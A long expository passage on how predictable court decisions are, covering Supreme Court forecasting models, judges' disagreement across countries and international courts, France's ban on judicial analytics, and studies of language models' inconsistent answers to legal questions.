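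### Five forecasts of one term

*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz 2026) compares old and new methods on the 2024 term, when the Court reversed in 41 of 56 cases. The table's skill column is calculated from the accuracy figures.

| Method | Outcomes correct | Skill above "always reverse" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always "reverse" | 73% | 0% |
| The 2002 project's method, with newer data | 72% | −4% |
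| Katz and colleagues' model, limited to facts known at oral argument | 73% | 0% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | 11% |
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 33% |

Stiglitz fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model, on the briefs, lower-court rulings and oral arguments from the 2010 to 2023 terms. The model estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse, and a simulation uses those probabilities to calculate the probable outcome.

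The 82 per cent is impressive but is based on very few cases. Stiglitz's figures for each type of outcome imply that the model predicted only nine affirmances and was right about seven. In the other 47 cases it made the same forecast as "always reverse", so it did better than that rule in seven cases and worse in two. Tossing a coin for each of those nine cases would get seven or more right about 9 per cent of the time.

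Much of the model's accuracy came from the oral argument transcripts. A version trained without them got 71 per cent of outcomes right, slightly less than always predicting reversal would have. But the justices' questions can give a wrong impression of how they will rule. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, gives the example of *Chatrie v. United States*, about police use of phone-location records. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to permit the practice. The justices then held by six to three that obtaining the records was a search, so the constitutional limits on police searches apply to it.

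The crowd was much better at predicting votes than outcomes. In the 2024 term it got 81 per cent of votes right, a skill of 46 per cent given that 65 per cent of votes were to reverse. So the players knew a good deal about individual justices, but this barely helped them predict who would win.

### When the answer leaks into the forecast

*Leakage*, in which information about the result reaches the model in advance, can make a forecasting study overstate its success. The original version of Katz and colleagues' model uses the time since oral argument, because the Court tends to announce unanimous decisions quickly. This is legitimate in a forecast that is updated every week, but the information isn't available on the day of the argument. On the 2024 term, the model scored 75 per cent with information of this kind and 73 per cent without it, so its entire lead over always predicting reversal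 came from information that became available after the argument.

Leakage can also occur when researchers split cases at random into training and test sets. Stiglitz points out that cases from the same term share influences such as the political mood and relations among the justices, so a model trained on half of a term has learned something about the other half. Aaron Kaufman and colleagues split their cases this way in a study that reported 74 per cent accuracy on outcomes. Stiglitz avoided the problem by keeping the whole 2024 term out of the training data. However, he used other language models to extract information from the filings, and if any of those had been trained on news of the 2024 decisions, their summaries could have contained clues to the results.

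The problem is most serious when the model's input is the judgment itself. Researchers have trained programs on the text of published judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to predict whether the court found a violation. Even if they delete the ruling and the legal reasoning, the court knew, or had nearly settled, the result when it approved the remaining statement of facts. A court that has found a prisoner's treatment inhuman is likely to describe the cell in more detail than one that has rejected the complaint. A program that picks up such cues is recognising a decision the court has already made. Its accuracy doesn't show that it could help a prisoner's lawyer predict what the court will do, and is weak evidence of whether the facts and the law determined the answer. A real forecast would have to rely on documents from before the decision, such as the prisoner's application and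 the government's reply.

### Language models and imaginary splits

The October 2025 term provided a cleaner test of language models, because the models came out before the Court had decided any of the term's argued cases. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 predict every argued case. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions with surprising accuracy, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the case. The models also predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

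Such a forecast can still score well. Suppose the Court reverses unanimously in an immigration case, and a model predicted that the six conservative justices would vote to reverse and the three liberals to affirm. Although the model wrongly predicted an ideological split, it got the outcome and two thirds of the votes right.

An informal test on the previous term found the same tendency. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* quotes a book author who gave the briefs from each case to a popular AI model. The model predicted that 21 per cent of decisions would be unanimous and 42 per cent six to three, but the actual figures were 42 and 15 per cent. Newer models may do better than these year-old ones, but Stillwell and Harrington's criticism of the scoring would apply to any model.

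### Unanimity and voting blocs

Truscott and Feldman (2025) report in *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* that the US Supreme Court justices were unanimous in 42 per cent of cases in the 2024 term, down from 44 per cent the term before and 50 per cent the term before that. The three liberal justices dissented together against the six conservatives in only 9 per cent of the 2024 cases. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the 2024 unanimity rate was below the average for the last two decades, and quotes Feldman as saying that unanimity has "really been going down".

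Voting blocs were more visible in the 2025 term than in the previous one. The justices decided 28.8 per cent of cases by six to three, almost double the previous term's share, according to SCOTUSblog figures quoted by News From The States. News From The States also reports that the liberal justices dissented together in almost a quarter of the cases. A model that always predicted a six-to-three split would have been right more often in 2025 than in 2024 without modelling the law any better.

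Unanimous decisions are better evidence of legal determinacy than most statistics about the Supreme Court. About half of the Court's docket consists of questions that lower courts have answered differently, yet nine justices with very different outlooks often agree on the result. In some of those cases, presumably, the law had an answer and the courts on one side of the conflict missed it. But the justices discuss their cases, and they may agree on a narrow ground to avoid a harder question that would have split them.

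### Law, politics or habit

The 2002 model predicted three quarters of the outcomes without using any legal texts, but this does not by itself support the sceptics, because features that have nothing to do with law can predict results that the law has settled. If a statute plainly required employers to win a certain kind of claim, a model using only which party was the employer would predict every such case correctly. Martin and colleagues allow that the 2002 model's features may capture legal differences, but only incidentally and in a very general way.

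The experts' poor results are harder for a defender of determinacy to explain. If the law usually determined the outcome, experts should have beaten a program with no understanding of the cases. A defender could reply that the experts were predicting what the Court would do, not saying what the law required. A professor could think that a statute had one clear meaning and still expect five justices to misread it. A defender could also point out that the experts did beat the model in procedural cases, where politics matters least.

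Ideology accounts for some of the Court's predictability. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted eight of the nine cases decided six to three, and 90 per cent of those decided in June, when many of the most controversial rulings appear. It correctly predicted only six of the ten cases decided seven to two, so a sharply divided Court can be easier to predict than a nearly united one. But ideology does not explain everything. The model did best on the votes of the two most liberal justices, Sotomayor and Jackson, at 86 per cent each, but worst on those of Alito, one of the two most conservative, at 67 per cent.

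Some of the model's mistakes suggest that law mattered. In *Thompson v. United States*, it predicted that Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold a conviction for lying to a federal agency, probably because they rarely side with criminal defendants. They voted to reverse because the statute punishes "false" statements and the defendant's might have been only misleading. The model also correctly predicted just one of the term's six unanimous affirmances. In these cases, every justice who took part agreed with the lower court, as we would expect if the law was clear. The model had little political signal to use, so it fell back on the usual result, a reversal. The law can therefore be clear to judges who have studied a question for months even when it is too hard for a forecaster to work out.

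Stiglitz proposes using predictability to measure how well each area of law guides the people subject to it. His model correctly predicted 92 per cent of outcomes in 12 judicial power cases and 60 per cent in 10 criminal procedure cases, and he suggests that criminal procedure may have more of what Hart called open texture. He acknowledges that the model may have learned some areas of law less well, and that defendants facing prison may pursue doubtful claims that a company would drop.

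In two areas of law, the model was also no more accurate than a rule of always predicting reversal. The same results imply that the Court reversed in six of the ten criminal procedure cases, so the rule would have scored 60 per cent, the same as the model. In the 16 cases on economic activity, the model predicted reversal every time and was right in 12. It beat the rule only in the 12 judicial power cases, where the rule would have scored 75 per cent, and these are too few to compare one area of law with another.

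### The Court's choice of its own cases

According to Bomboy (2026) in *The Supreme Court in Review*, the Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases and heard 59 in the 2025 term. The parties have already settled or abandoned most disputes with an obvious answer, and the justices pick questions on which lower courts disagree. Stiglitz's model rated very few cases as near-certain losses for either side, which is consistent with this selection. He argues that Supreme Court cases are probably the least predictable in the legal system, so if a model can get 82 per cent of them right, the law elsewhere is likely to be more predictable.

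That is probably true of outcomes, but it doesn't follow that the law determines them. Much of the 82 per cent comes from the Court's tendency to reverse, which arises because justices have little reason to review rulings they think are correct. The courts of appeals usually affirm, partly because they defer to trial judges, and "always affirm" would have been right about 92 per cent of the time in 2025. Forecasts would be more accurate in those courts even if the law there were no clearer.

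The justices' choices also change from term to term. Overley (2026), in *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits*, reports that they found fault with the circuits' rulings less often in the 2025 term than in several previous terms. A forecaster who always predicted reversal would therefore have done worse that term, even if the law had not changed.

Fifty-nine cases are also only about a quarter of 1 per cent of the appeals that the regional circuits decide on the merits in a year. Whether the law settled all of them or none would make almost no difference to the share of federal appeals that it settles.

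## Judges in civil-law countries and on international courts

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from the United States, where politicians choose federal judges and the judges sign their opinions. The United States also belongs to the *common law* tradition, which began in England and in which courts develop much of the law through their decisions. Judges in the *civil law* tradition, which covers most of continental Europe and Latin America, start from comprehensive codes that legislatures enact.

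In many civil-law countries, judging is a career. Most French judges join the bench young, after an examination and training at a state school, and rise through promotion. Because politicians don't choose them, researchers lack the party label that American studies rely on. A study that found no effect of politics on French judges' rulings could have done so because good data on their politics don't exist. Judges with the same training may also think alike, and a judge who hopes for promotion has some reason to avoid eccentric rulings. Detailed codes might reduce disagreement too, by answering more questions in advance, but judges who think alike would agree even on questions the code left open.

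Another obstacle is that some courts publish no dissents. French courts issue a single judgment in the name of the whole court, and so does the Court of Justice of the European Union. *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), by the legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen, attributes the EU court's practice to early French influence.

Constitutional courts are closer to the American model, because politicians choose many of their judges. In Germany, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat each elect half of the Federal Constitutional Court by a two-thirds majority, so the main parties have to accept one another's candidates, and candidates whom the other side finds extreme are unlikely to be elected. A small gap between the votes of judges proposed by different parties would therefore be weak evidence that the German constitution is clear. Italy's constitutional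 court publishes no dissents, so researchers can't measure such a gap from its judges' votes.

### One appeal before judges from seven countries

Researchers can avoid both obstacles by giving judges the same case and asking each to decide it alone. In *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (2020), an early version of *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues extended the American war-crimes experiment to 299 judges from seven countries, recruited at training seminars. They couldn't find a suitable group in England, so the common-law judges came from India and the United States.

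| Country | Tradition | Judges | Average time (minutes) | Average length of reasons (words in English) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argentina | civil | 31 | 37 | 168 |
| Brazil | civil | 33 | 32 | 165 |
| China | civil | 47 | 28 | 74 |
| France | civil | 43 | 37 | 262 |
| Germany | civil | 74 | 36 | 227 |
| India | common | 42 | 40 | 155 |
| United States | common | 29 | 36 | 94 |

Each judge had up to 55 minutes to uphold or overturn the officer's conviction for aiding and abetting war crimes. As in the American version, the officer was either a regretful Croat or a hateful Serb. This time there were three possible precedents:

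- a disguised copy of the tribunal's real decision in the case behind the experiment, *Prosecutor v. Perišić*, which overturned the conviction on exactly the same facts
- a decision that defined aiding and abetting in a way that favoured the officer, but only in passing
- a decision in which another panel of the same appeal chamber rejected the reasoning of *Perišić* at length

The tribunal's appeal judges had therefore given opposite answers to the question. The researchers edited the third decision so its readers wouldn't learn about the first.

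Judges who read the third decision upheld the conviction 6 percentage points more often than those who read *Perišić*, and 5 points more often than those who read the passing definition. They upheld the Serb's conviction 9 points more often than the Croat's. If none of these factors had any effect, gaps at least this large would arise by chance 16, 19 and 6 per cent of the time respectively, so none of the three effects is firmly established. The judges also chose a prison sentence after reading instructions that gave 10, 25 or 40 years as an example. Those who saw a longer example tended to choose a longer sentence. The correlation was only 0.16, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

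The American experiment used weak precedents, so it left open whether judges would disregard a decision on identical facts. Many of these judges did disregard one. Whichever precedent they read, 65 to 90 per cent of them upheld the conviction. Two judges picked at random would therefore have disagreed 18 to 46 per cent of the time.

Spamann and colleagues conclude that precedent can't have had much more influence than sympathy for the defendant did. But their margin of error is wide enough that the odds of upholding the conviction could be four times as high with the hostile precedent as with *Perišić*, for example if 80 per cent of judges upheld it rather than 50 per cent. An effect that large would be much of the influence that lawyers expect precedent to have.

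The precedents also came from the same court that the judges were pretending to sit on, and courts can usually depart from their own decisions but not from a higher court's. The researchers point out that American courts have all followed *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, though lower courts know that the Supreme Court would reverse them if they didn't. *Obergefell* cited more than a hundred precedents, none directly on point, and the researchers suspect that such precedents have little effect on decisions.

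Common-law judges did not follow precedent more closely than the others, though lawyers might expect them to. The American judges upheld the conviction more often after reading the passing definition, which favoured the officer, than after reading the decision against him. Every Indian judge who read *Perišić* upheld the conviction anyway. In a separate analysis, the Chinese judges, who don't work in a system of binding precedent, did respond to the precedents. Each national group is small, so no single country's result is strong evidence by itself.

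The computer also recorded which document each judge had on screen at every moment. To compare two judges, the researchers counted the deletions, insertions and replacements needed to turn one judge's sequence of documents into the other's. Country explained about 4 per cent of the variation in these sequences, far more than it would by chance. The distinction between common and civil law explained less than 1 per cent. When the researchers compared each possible pair of countries with the other five, 5 of the 21 pairs differed more from the rest than India and the United States, the two common-law countries, did.

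The two common-law countries differed greatly from each other. American judges spent the smallest share of their time on the statute and the second-largest on the precedent, while Indian judges spent the second-largest share on the statute and the second-smallest on the precedent. Their written reasons differed in the same way, with the two countries at opposite extremes in how often judges mentioned precedent. Two countries are too few to represent the common law, and the order in which judges open documents is limited evidence of how they think. Still, the test would probably have detected a substantial difference, since in simulations it nearly always detected when the two groups differed for only 5 per cent of the time.

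The researchers used an international case so that no country's judges had the advantage of applying their own law. That was sensible for comparing judges, but the experiment can't show whether detailed codes leave fewer questions open. To test that, researchers would need French judges to decide a dispute under the French civil code and American judges to decide the same dispute under American precedents. If the French judges disagreed among themselves less than the American judges did, the code might be the reason.

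### French asylum decisions and the ban on profiling judges

In 2016 Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine-learning expert, published an analysis of French asylum decisions. According to Verfassungsblog, some judges rejected almost every application and others very few, although the cases were randomly distributed. If, for example, one judge rejected 95 per cent of applications and another 20 per cent, Fischman's formula implies that they would disagree in between 75 and 85 per cent of cases. Judges with the same training and legal code can apparently differ as much as the American asylum judges did.

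The comparison is reliable only to the extent that cases are randomly distributed among judges. A judge who mostly handled fast-track claims from countries that the government considers safe, for example, would reject more claims without being stricter. Comparing European countries is harder because applicants aren't randomly assigned to them. EU law defines a refugee in the same words for most member states, but differences in national grant rates may still reflect who applied where.

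French judges didn't respond when Benesty sent them his analysis before publishing it. After he also set up a website where anyone could compare judges, judges sent him many emails, and the administrative judges' union published critical articles. A government commission recommended legal reform in 2017. In March 2019 a new law prohibited the reuse of judges' personal data for "evaluating, analyzing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices", as translated in ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

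The asylum figures were probably only part of the reason for the ban. Legal Futures' *French law banning naming of judges “will not stop analytics”* says the ban was apparently aimed at companies that sell predictions to litigants, and that judges were also alarmed by data suggesting that some of them routinely rejected asylum claims.

Langford and Madsen argue that the law is broad enough to cover traditional scholarship, such as an article that attributes a doctrine to particular judges. Its wording concerns judges' identities, so researchers can presumably still compare the grant rates of whole courts. But courts in Paris and Marseille receive different mixes of applicants. The most convincing comparison is between judges who are assigned cases from the same pool, which requires telling the judges apart.

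The judges argued for the ban on the grounds that publishing named statistics would press them to move towards the average and so interfere with their independence. If they are right, publication would also make disagreement between judges a worse measure of how clear the law is. A strict judge who started to grant more claims to avoid an embarrassing figure would disagree less often with colleagues, but the law would be no clearer, and the judge's earlier decisions might have been the correct ones.

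### National judges on the International Court of Justice

Researchers studying international courts can use a judge's nationality the way American researchers use the party of the appointing president. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states and normally sits with fifteen permanent judges, each from a different country. A state with no judge of its nationality on the bench may appoint an *ad hoc* judge for the case. The court's judgments show how each judge voted.

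Judges on the International Court of Justice usually vote for their home state or the state that appointed them when it is a party to the case. Ma and Guo (2017), in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, cite Il Ro Suh's count of votes at the court and its predecessor between 1922 and 1967. Ad hoc judges voted for the government that had appointed them about 91 per cent of the time, and permanent judges voted for their home state about 70 per cent of the time. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found that, across all judges from 1946 to 2004, the figure for home and appointing states combined was about 90 per cent.

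If the judges from two opposing states each backed their own side 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other, they would vote against each other in 82 per cent of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). If every case had one right answer, at least one of them would be wrong in each of those cases.

National judges' votes rarely decide a case at the International Court of Justice, since there are at most two national judges on a full bench of seventeen and they tend to vote on opposite sides. In 2014 Australia won a case against Japanese whaling in the Antarctic by twelve votes to four. Japan's judge was in the minority, with the judges from France, Morocco and Somalia. In 2015 the court rejected Croatia's claim of genocide against Serbia by fifteen votes to two, and one of the two dissenters was the judge Croatia had appointed.

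A preference for similar countries could matter more, because it might affect all the other votes. Posner and de Figueiredo found that judges whose own state was not involved favoured the side that resembled it in wealth, culture or political system. For political systems, the similarity measure is

|*J* − *R*| − |*J* − *A*|,

where *J*, *R* and *A* are the democracy scores of the judge's state, the respondent and the applicant (the state that brought the case). Ma and Guo use a scale from −10 for the most authoritarian states to 10 for the most democratic. If the judge's state scores 8, the applicant 9 and the respondent −7, the measure is 15 − 1 = 14, and a positive figure means that the judge's state is closer to the applicant. If judges with positive figures vote for applicants more often than judges with negative ones, similarity seems to influence them.

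Ma and Guo repeated the analysis for 2005 to 2016 and found strong evidence that judges favour their home or appointing states, and states that share a majority language with their own. They do not list wealth or political system among the patterns, so those earlier findings may not have lasted. The newer votes are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be, because the court had 32 contested cases in the period, and the fifteen or so judges in each heard the same arguments and discussed the case together. A few unusual disputes could produce an apparent preference.

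The method also counts each judge as voting for one side, although most cases raise several issues. A judge who finds that the respondent broke a treaty but denies the applicant compensation has to count as supporting one side or the other.

Defenders of national judges argue that a state's own judge is the most likely to notice if the other judges misunderstand the state's argument, and can make sure that any rejection of it is properly reasoned. Lord Phillimore, who helped to draft the predecessor court's statute in 1920, said that states' national judges would "protect their interests" as well as explain unfamiliar legal systems. On that view, an ad hoc judge's vote is hardly evidence about the law, because everyone expects the judge to be partial.

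Some of the gap between 91 and 70 per cent also has an innocent explanation. A government chooses its ad hoc judge after it knows what the dispute is about, so it can pick someone who already agrees with its reading of the treaty. The 70 per cent for permanent judges also needs to be compared with a base rate. If colleagues from uninvolved countries supported the same states 60 per cent of the time, nationality would account for only 10 percentage points.

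### Activists and sceptics in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights also has one judge for each member state, and its judges may publish dissents. In *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, Voeten used those dissents to estimate each judge's *ideal point*, a position on a line chosen to best fit the pattern of votes. A judge who finds a violation in every case where a colleague does, and in some others, is placed closer than that colleague to the end that favours finding violations.

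The main division among the judges was between activism, or willingness to extend the court's reach, and restraint. Neither legal culture nor the human rights records of their home countries explained which judges were activists. The finding on legal culture agrees with the seven-country experiment, in which the distinction between common and civil law explained almost nothing. The division also makes error harder to estimate, because activist and restrained judges may both be trying to apply the European Convention on Human Rights faithfully but disagree about how far a text from 1950 should reach. Dworkin would say that one of them has the better interpretation, while Hart could say that in some cases the convention permits either.

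Some differences between the judges depended on whether they could be reappointed. Until 2010 Strasbourg judges could serve again if their government nominated them, which gave them a reason not to offend it. Since then each judge has served a single term. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, compared judges' opinions under the two systems. Judges with non-renewable terms wrote more opinions. More of these opinions criticised the state that had appointed the judge, and fewer defended it. These judges were also more likely to describe violations as systemic problems.

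The reform did not change the rights in the convention, so Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy's result suggests that some earlier opinions reflected the judges' career prospects, which would be bias rather than a gap in the law. But the reform also changed how the court handled weak applications, which may have altered the mix of cases in which judges wrote opinions. A judge can also criticise a government at length in an opinion and still vote as before.

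### Disagreement that courts don't publish

Like the court in Strasbourg, the EU court in Luxembourg has a judge from every member state. Strasbourg's dissents show a division between activist and restrained judges. Luxembourg may well have a similar division, but the court doesn't allow dissents that would show it. Some disagreement is still visible, because in many cases an independent adviser, the *Advocate General*, publishes an opinion before the court decides. When the court rejects that opinion, we know that at least two well-informed lawyers disagreed. Comparing the court's chambers, the smaller groups of judges who decide most cases, is less reliable than comparing American panels. The court's president assigns each case to a lead judge instead of drawing lots, so different chambers may receive different kinds of case.

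Deciding in groups makes results more consistent, as well as hiding disagreement. Suppose that, in every case, 80 per cent of a court's judges favour one result. Two judges deciding alone would reach different results 32 per cent of the time. Two panels of three judges voting independently would differ 19 per cent of the time, and two panels of five would differ 11 per cent of the time, though the law would be equally clear whatever the panel size. Larger panels wouldn't make results more consistent on a question that divided the judges equally, since any two panels would still differ half the time.

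When judges' politics predicts little about a court's decisions, the law may be clearer, the judges may be more alike, or their disagreements may be better hidden. Similarity among judges can be temporary, as in the American courts of appeals, where all-Republican and all-Democratic panels began to differ consistently only in the mid-1980s. The effect of clear law would be easier to identify by comparing how often the same judges agree on questions that a code answers and on questions that it leaves to them. If clear law produces agreement, they should agree much more on the first kind, whatever their training.

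The seven-country experiment removed the effect of secrecy, because each judge decided alone and the researchers saw every answer. The judges disagreed often, and how they worked through the case varied mostly among judges from the same country. So when a French or German court publishes a single judgment on a question like this one, its judges could easily have been divided. But the question was unusually hard, since the tribunal's own appeal judges had already split on it. The experiment is weak evidence of how often French judges would disagree over an unpaid invoice or a late delivery, disputes that their code was written to settle.

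## Language models given the same law and the same facts

Each judge in the seven-country experiment answered once. Asking the same judge again the next morning would have shown little, because the judge would have remembered the file. A language model doesn't remember earlier sessions unless someone sets it up to, so researchers can give it an identical case twenty times, reword the question, and then try another model. This lets them separate four questions that studies of judges can rarely keep apart:

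- Does a model repeat its answer when someone asks again in the same words (*run-to-run consistency*)?
- Does the answer survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- Do different models give the same answer (*cross-model consistency*)?
- Do the models' answers match those of judges, lawyers or ordinary readers?

A model that does well on one of these measures may do badly on the others. A useless model that found for the claimant in every case would still give the same answer every time, however the case was worded.

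### Why identical input can give different answers

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

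Language models often give different answers to the same legal question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) say that outsiders can't be sure why, because companies keep the workings of their models private, but they list some likely causes. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right gets 1.00, because each small number disappears in the rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. A company may also send the same request to servers with slightly different hardware, or split it between processors that finish in a different order each time.

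Discrepancies this small matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But a long legal analysis has many places where this happens, and once one token differs, the model generates the rest from different text. Some models don't offer a temperature of 0. OpenAI fixed the temperature of its reasoning model o1 at 1, so some variation was inevitable.

### Five hundred close appeals, twenty times each

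Blair-Stanek and Van Durme started from 500 decisions of the US courts of appeals in which one of the three judges had dissented. They left out disputes under state law, very short decisions, which are usually decided on simple procedural points, and very long ones, which are hard to summarise. They had o1 summarise each case in five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each side's strongest arguments. o1 also changed the names, because the models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. They then asked three models which party should win, repeating each question twenty times at temperature 0.

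They called a model unstable on a question if it chose each party at least once. The third column of the table is calculated from their figures, as explained below the table.

| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Chance that two runs differ | Agreement with the real court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 1 to 6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4 to 23% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 5 to 27% | 46.4% |

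The second column overstates how often a lawyer who asked twice would get two different answers, because a question counts as unstable even if 19 of its 20 answers agree. Two answers picked at random differ 10 per cent of the time if the split is 19 to 1, and 53 per cent of the time if it is 10 to 10. Multiplying the share of unstable questions by these two figures gives the range for how often two answers would differ. The true rate for GPT-4o and Gemini is probably in the lower part of that range, because a disproportionate number of their unstable questions had only one or two answers that differed from the rest.

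When an appeal splits three judges two to one, two of them picked at random will disagree two thirds of the time. Even Gemini was much more consistent across runs than those judges were with one another. But the comparison favors the models. The researchers chose these cases because a judge had dissented, and running one model twenty times is more like asking one judge on twenty different days than asking twenty judges.

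A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question and found no unsound analysis. The answers in each pair differed only in the weight they gave the arguments. In one case, about limits on commercial speech, the government had to show that its restriction was no more extensive than necessary. Each of the three models concluded in some runs that the restriction passed this test and in others that it failed.

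Most of the instability seems to be peculiar to each model. If it identified the questions that the law leaves open, all three models should have been unstable on the same questions, and mostly they weren't. All three were unstable on 24 questions, compared with the 11.5 we would expect if their instability were unrelated, and the correlations between the models' stability were only 0.12 to 0.18. There is some common element, which may well be the difficulty of the law.

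The models agreed with one another on 70 to 79 per cent of answers, far more than they agreed with the courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the models' similar training may explain this, or that the summaries leaned towards one side, whereas the court had the full record. They report that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance at matching the court, and Gemini slightly worse, with a margin of error of about one point. That margin treats the 10,000 answers from each model as independent, although most repeat earlier answers to the same question. With only 500 different questions, the margin is closer to four points, and none of the three results is clearly different from chance.

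The three models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so the percentages do not describe current models. In a smaller test, o1 was unstable on 14 of 50 questions, a lower rate than GPT-4o's despite o1's high temperature. Better reasoning may bring more consistency, but with only 50 questions, o1's true rate of instability could be between 16 and 40 per cent.

### Rewording the question

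In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, the legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested models on 2,000 machine-made paraphrases of each of five questions about contracts. He found that the answers were very sensitive to phrasing and also varied with the model and the method of extracting an answer from its output. Some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning of the question, in which case a different answer would be correct.

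Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, avoided this problem by writing nine fixed versions of one question. They were responding to American judges who had begun to consult chatbots about the ordinary meaning of words. In a 2024 appeal, Judge Kevin Newsom had asked them whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The researchers gave 15 models 138 short insurance scenarios of this kind and asked whether the policy covered the loss. The nine versions included "yes or no?", "no or yes?", a choice between two lettered options, and requests to agree or disagree with a statement that the policyholder was covered, or with a statement that the policyholder was not covered.

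Of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 scenarios, only nine produced the same conclusion under all nine wordings. Under the basic wording, six models gave the same answer to more than 92 per cent of the scenarios, and three of those gave the same answer to every one. Llama 70B, a model from Meta, was fairly large for the test, but the share of scenarios in which it found the loss covered shifted by about 45 percentage points when the question changed from whether it agreed that the person was covered to whether it agreed that the person was not.

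These results are much worse than a lawyer using a current chatbot would probably get. Fourteen of the fifteen models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and several had no training in following instructions. The researchers chose such models because judges had argued that training on huge amounts of ordinary text qualified a model to report ordinary meaning. They also took each model's answer from the probabilities of its first token, so it could not reason before answering. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as "do you disagree" followed by "not covered". GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, reached the same conclusion under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. It reached the same conclusion under all nine in only five scenarios, however, and a lawyer who knew which wordings produced a different answer could choose one to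 suit the client.

In a more recent but cruder check, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Arbel and Hoffman asked models about disputes arising under recently filed contracts. They asked in one session whether party A should win, and in another whether party B should. The answers were consistent about 85 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, a model must have backed both parties or neither, so which party it favoured depended on which one the question named.

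Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of 1,338 Americans who had been given the same scenarios in an earlier study. GPT-4 came closest, predicting the majority view in 83 per cent of scenarios. Always guessing "covered" would have scored 61 per cent. But GPT-4's score depended on the researchers using the human answers to set the cut-off between "yes" and "no".

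One of GPT-4's misses concerned a sculptor who fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her work in. The tub cracks and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17 per cent of people did. The question directed attention to the words "internal source", which certainly describe a bathtub, but most people presumably decided against coverage because paint isn't water.

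### The judges' experiments repeated on GPT

Like the law students, GPT-4o decided the war-crimes appeal based on the precedent, not the defendant's character. Posner and Saran called it a "formalist judge". They tried several ways of prompting it to decide more as the federal judges had, but none worked.

This kind of formalism makes decisions consistent, but it doesn't show that the law is determinate. Each file in the experiment contained only one of two conflicting precedents, so a model that follows whichever it is given will reach opposite results in two otherwise identical cases while obeying precedent in both. In a real appeal, the two sides would cite both decisions, and the model would have to choose between them, as the tribunal's judges did when they disagreed.

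The second replication used the car accident case in which judges had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-5, which was 100 per cent accurate, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* It was equally accurate under Wyoming's rule and South Dakota's standard, according to a passage from the paper quoted on the forum Hacker News. The University of Chicago Law School also reports that AI models applied the law in this case "with complete consistency and without mistake".

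The meaning of a perfect score is clear under the rule, because the law of the place of the accident governs and everyone knows where the accident happened. Under the standard, a perfect score depends on someone's decision about which state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Both parties lived in the same state, which is a good reason to apply its law. If that reason settles the question, GPT-5 was right and more than half of the judges who applied the standard were wrong. If a careful lawyer could give more weight to the place of the accident, the perfect score shows only that GPT-5 weighed the connections the same way each time, and in the way the scoring required.

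The study also compares GPT-5, asked repeatedly, with 61 judges asked once each. A single judge asked 61 times, with no memory of the case each time, might have been nearly as consistent as GPT-5. A like-for-like comparison would need answers from many different models.

Posner and Saran don't regard GPT's formalism as a point in its favour. In a passage quoted by the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton (2025), they argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome, and that this apparent weakness is a strength. They add that GPT decided much as law students do, so it must be a worse judge than professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. This doesn't seem to follow, because experience can make people better judges overall without every effect of experience being an improvement. In the war-crimes appeal, the defendant's character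 swayed the judges even though it had no bearing on the question before them.

In a 2026 lecture, Posner gave a different reason for preferring human judges. A model can produce a plausible legal argument, but that argument may not be what produced its decision. In a close case, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". American judges aren't allowed to literally flip coins. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a hard child custody case by tossing a coin and was removed from the bench by the state's supreme court.

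### Opposite advice from consistent models

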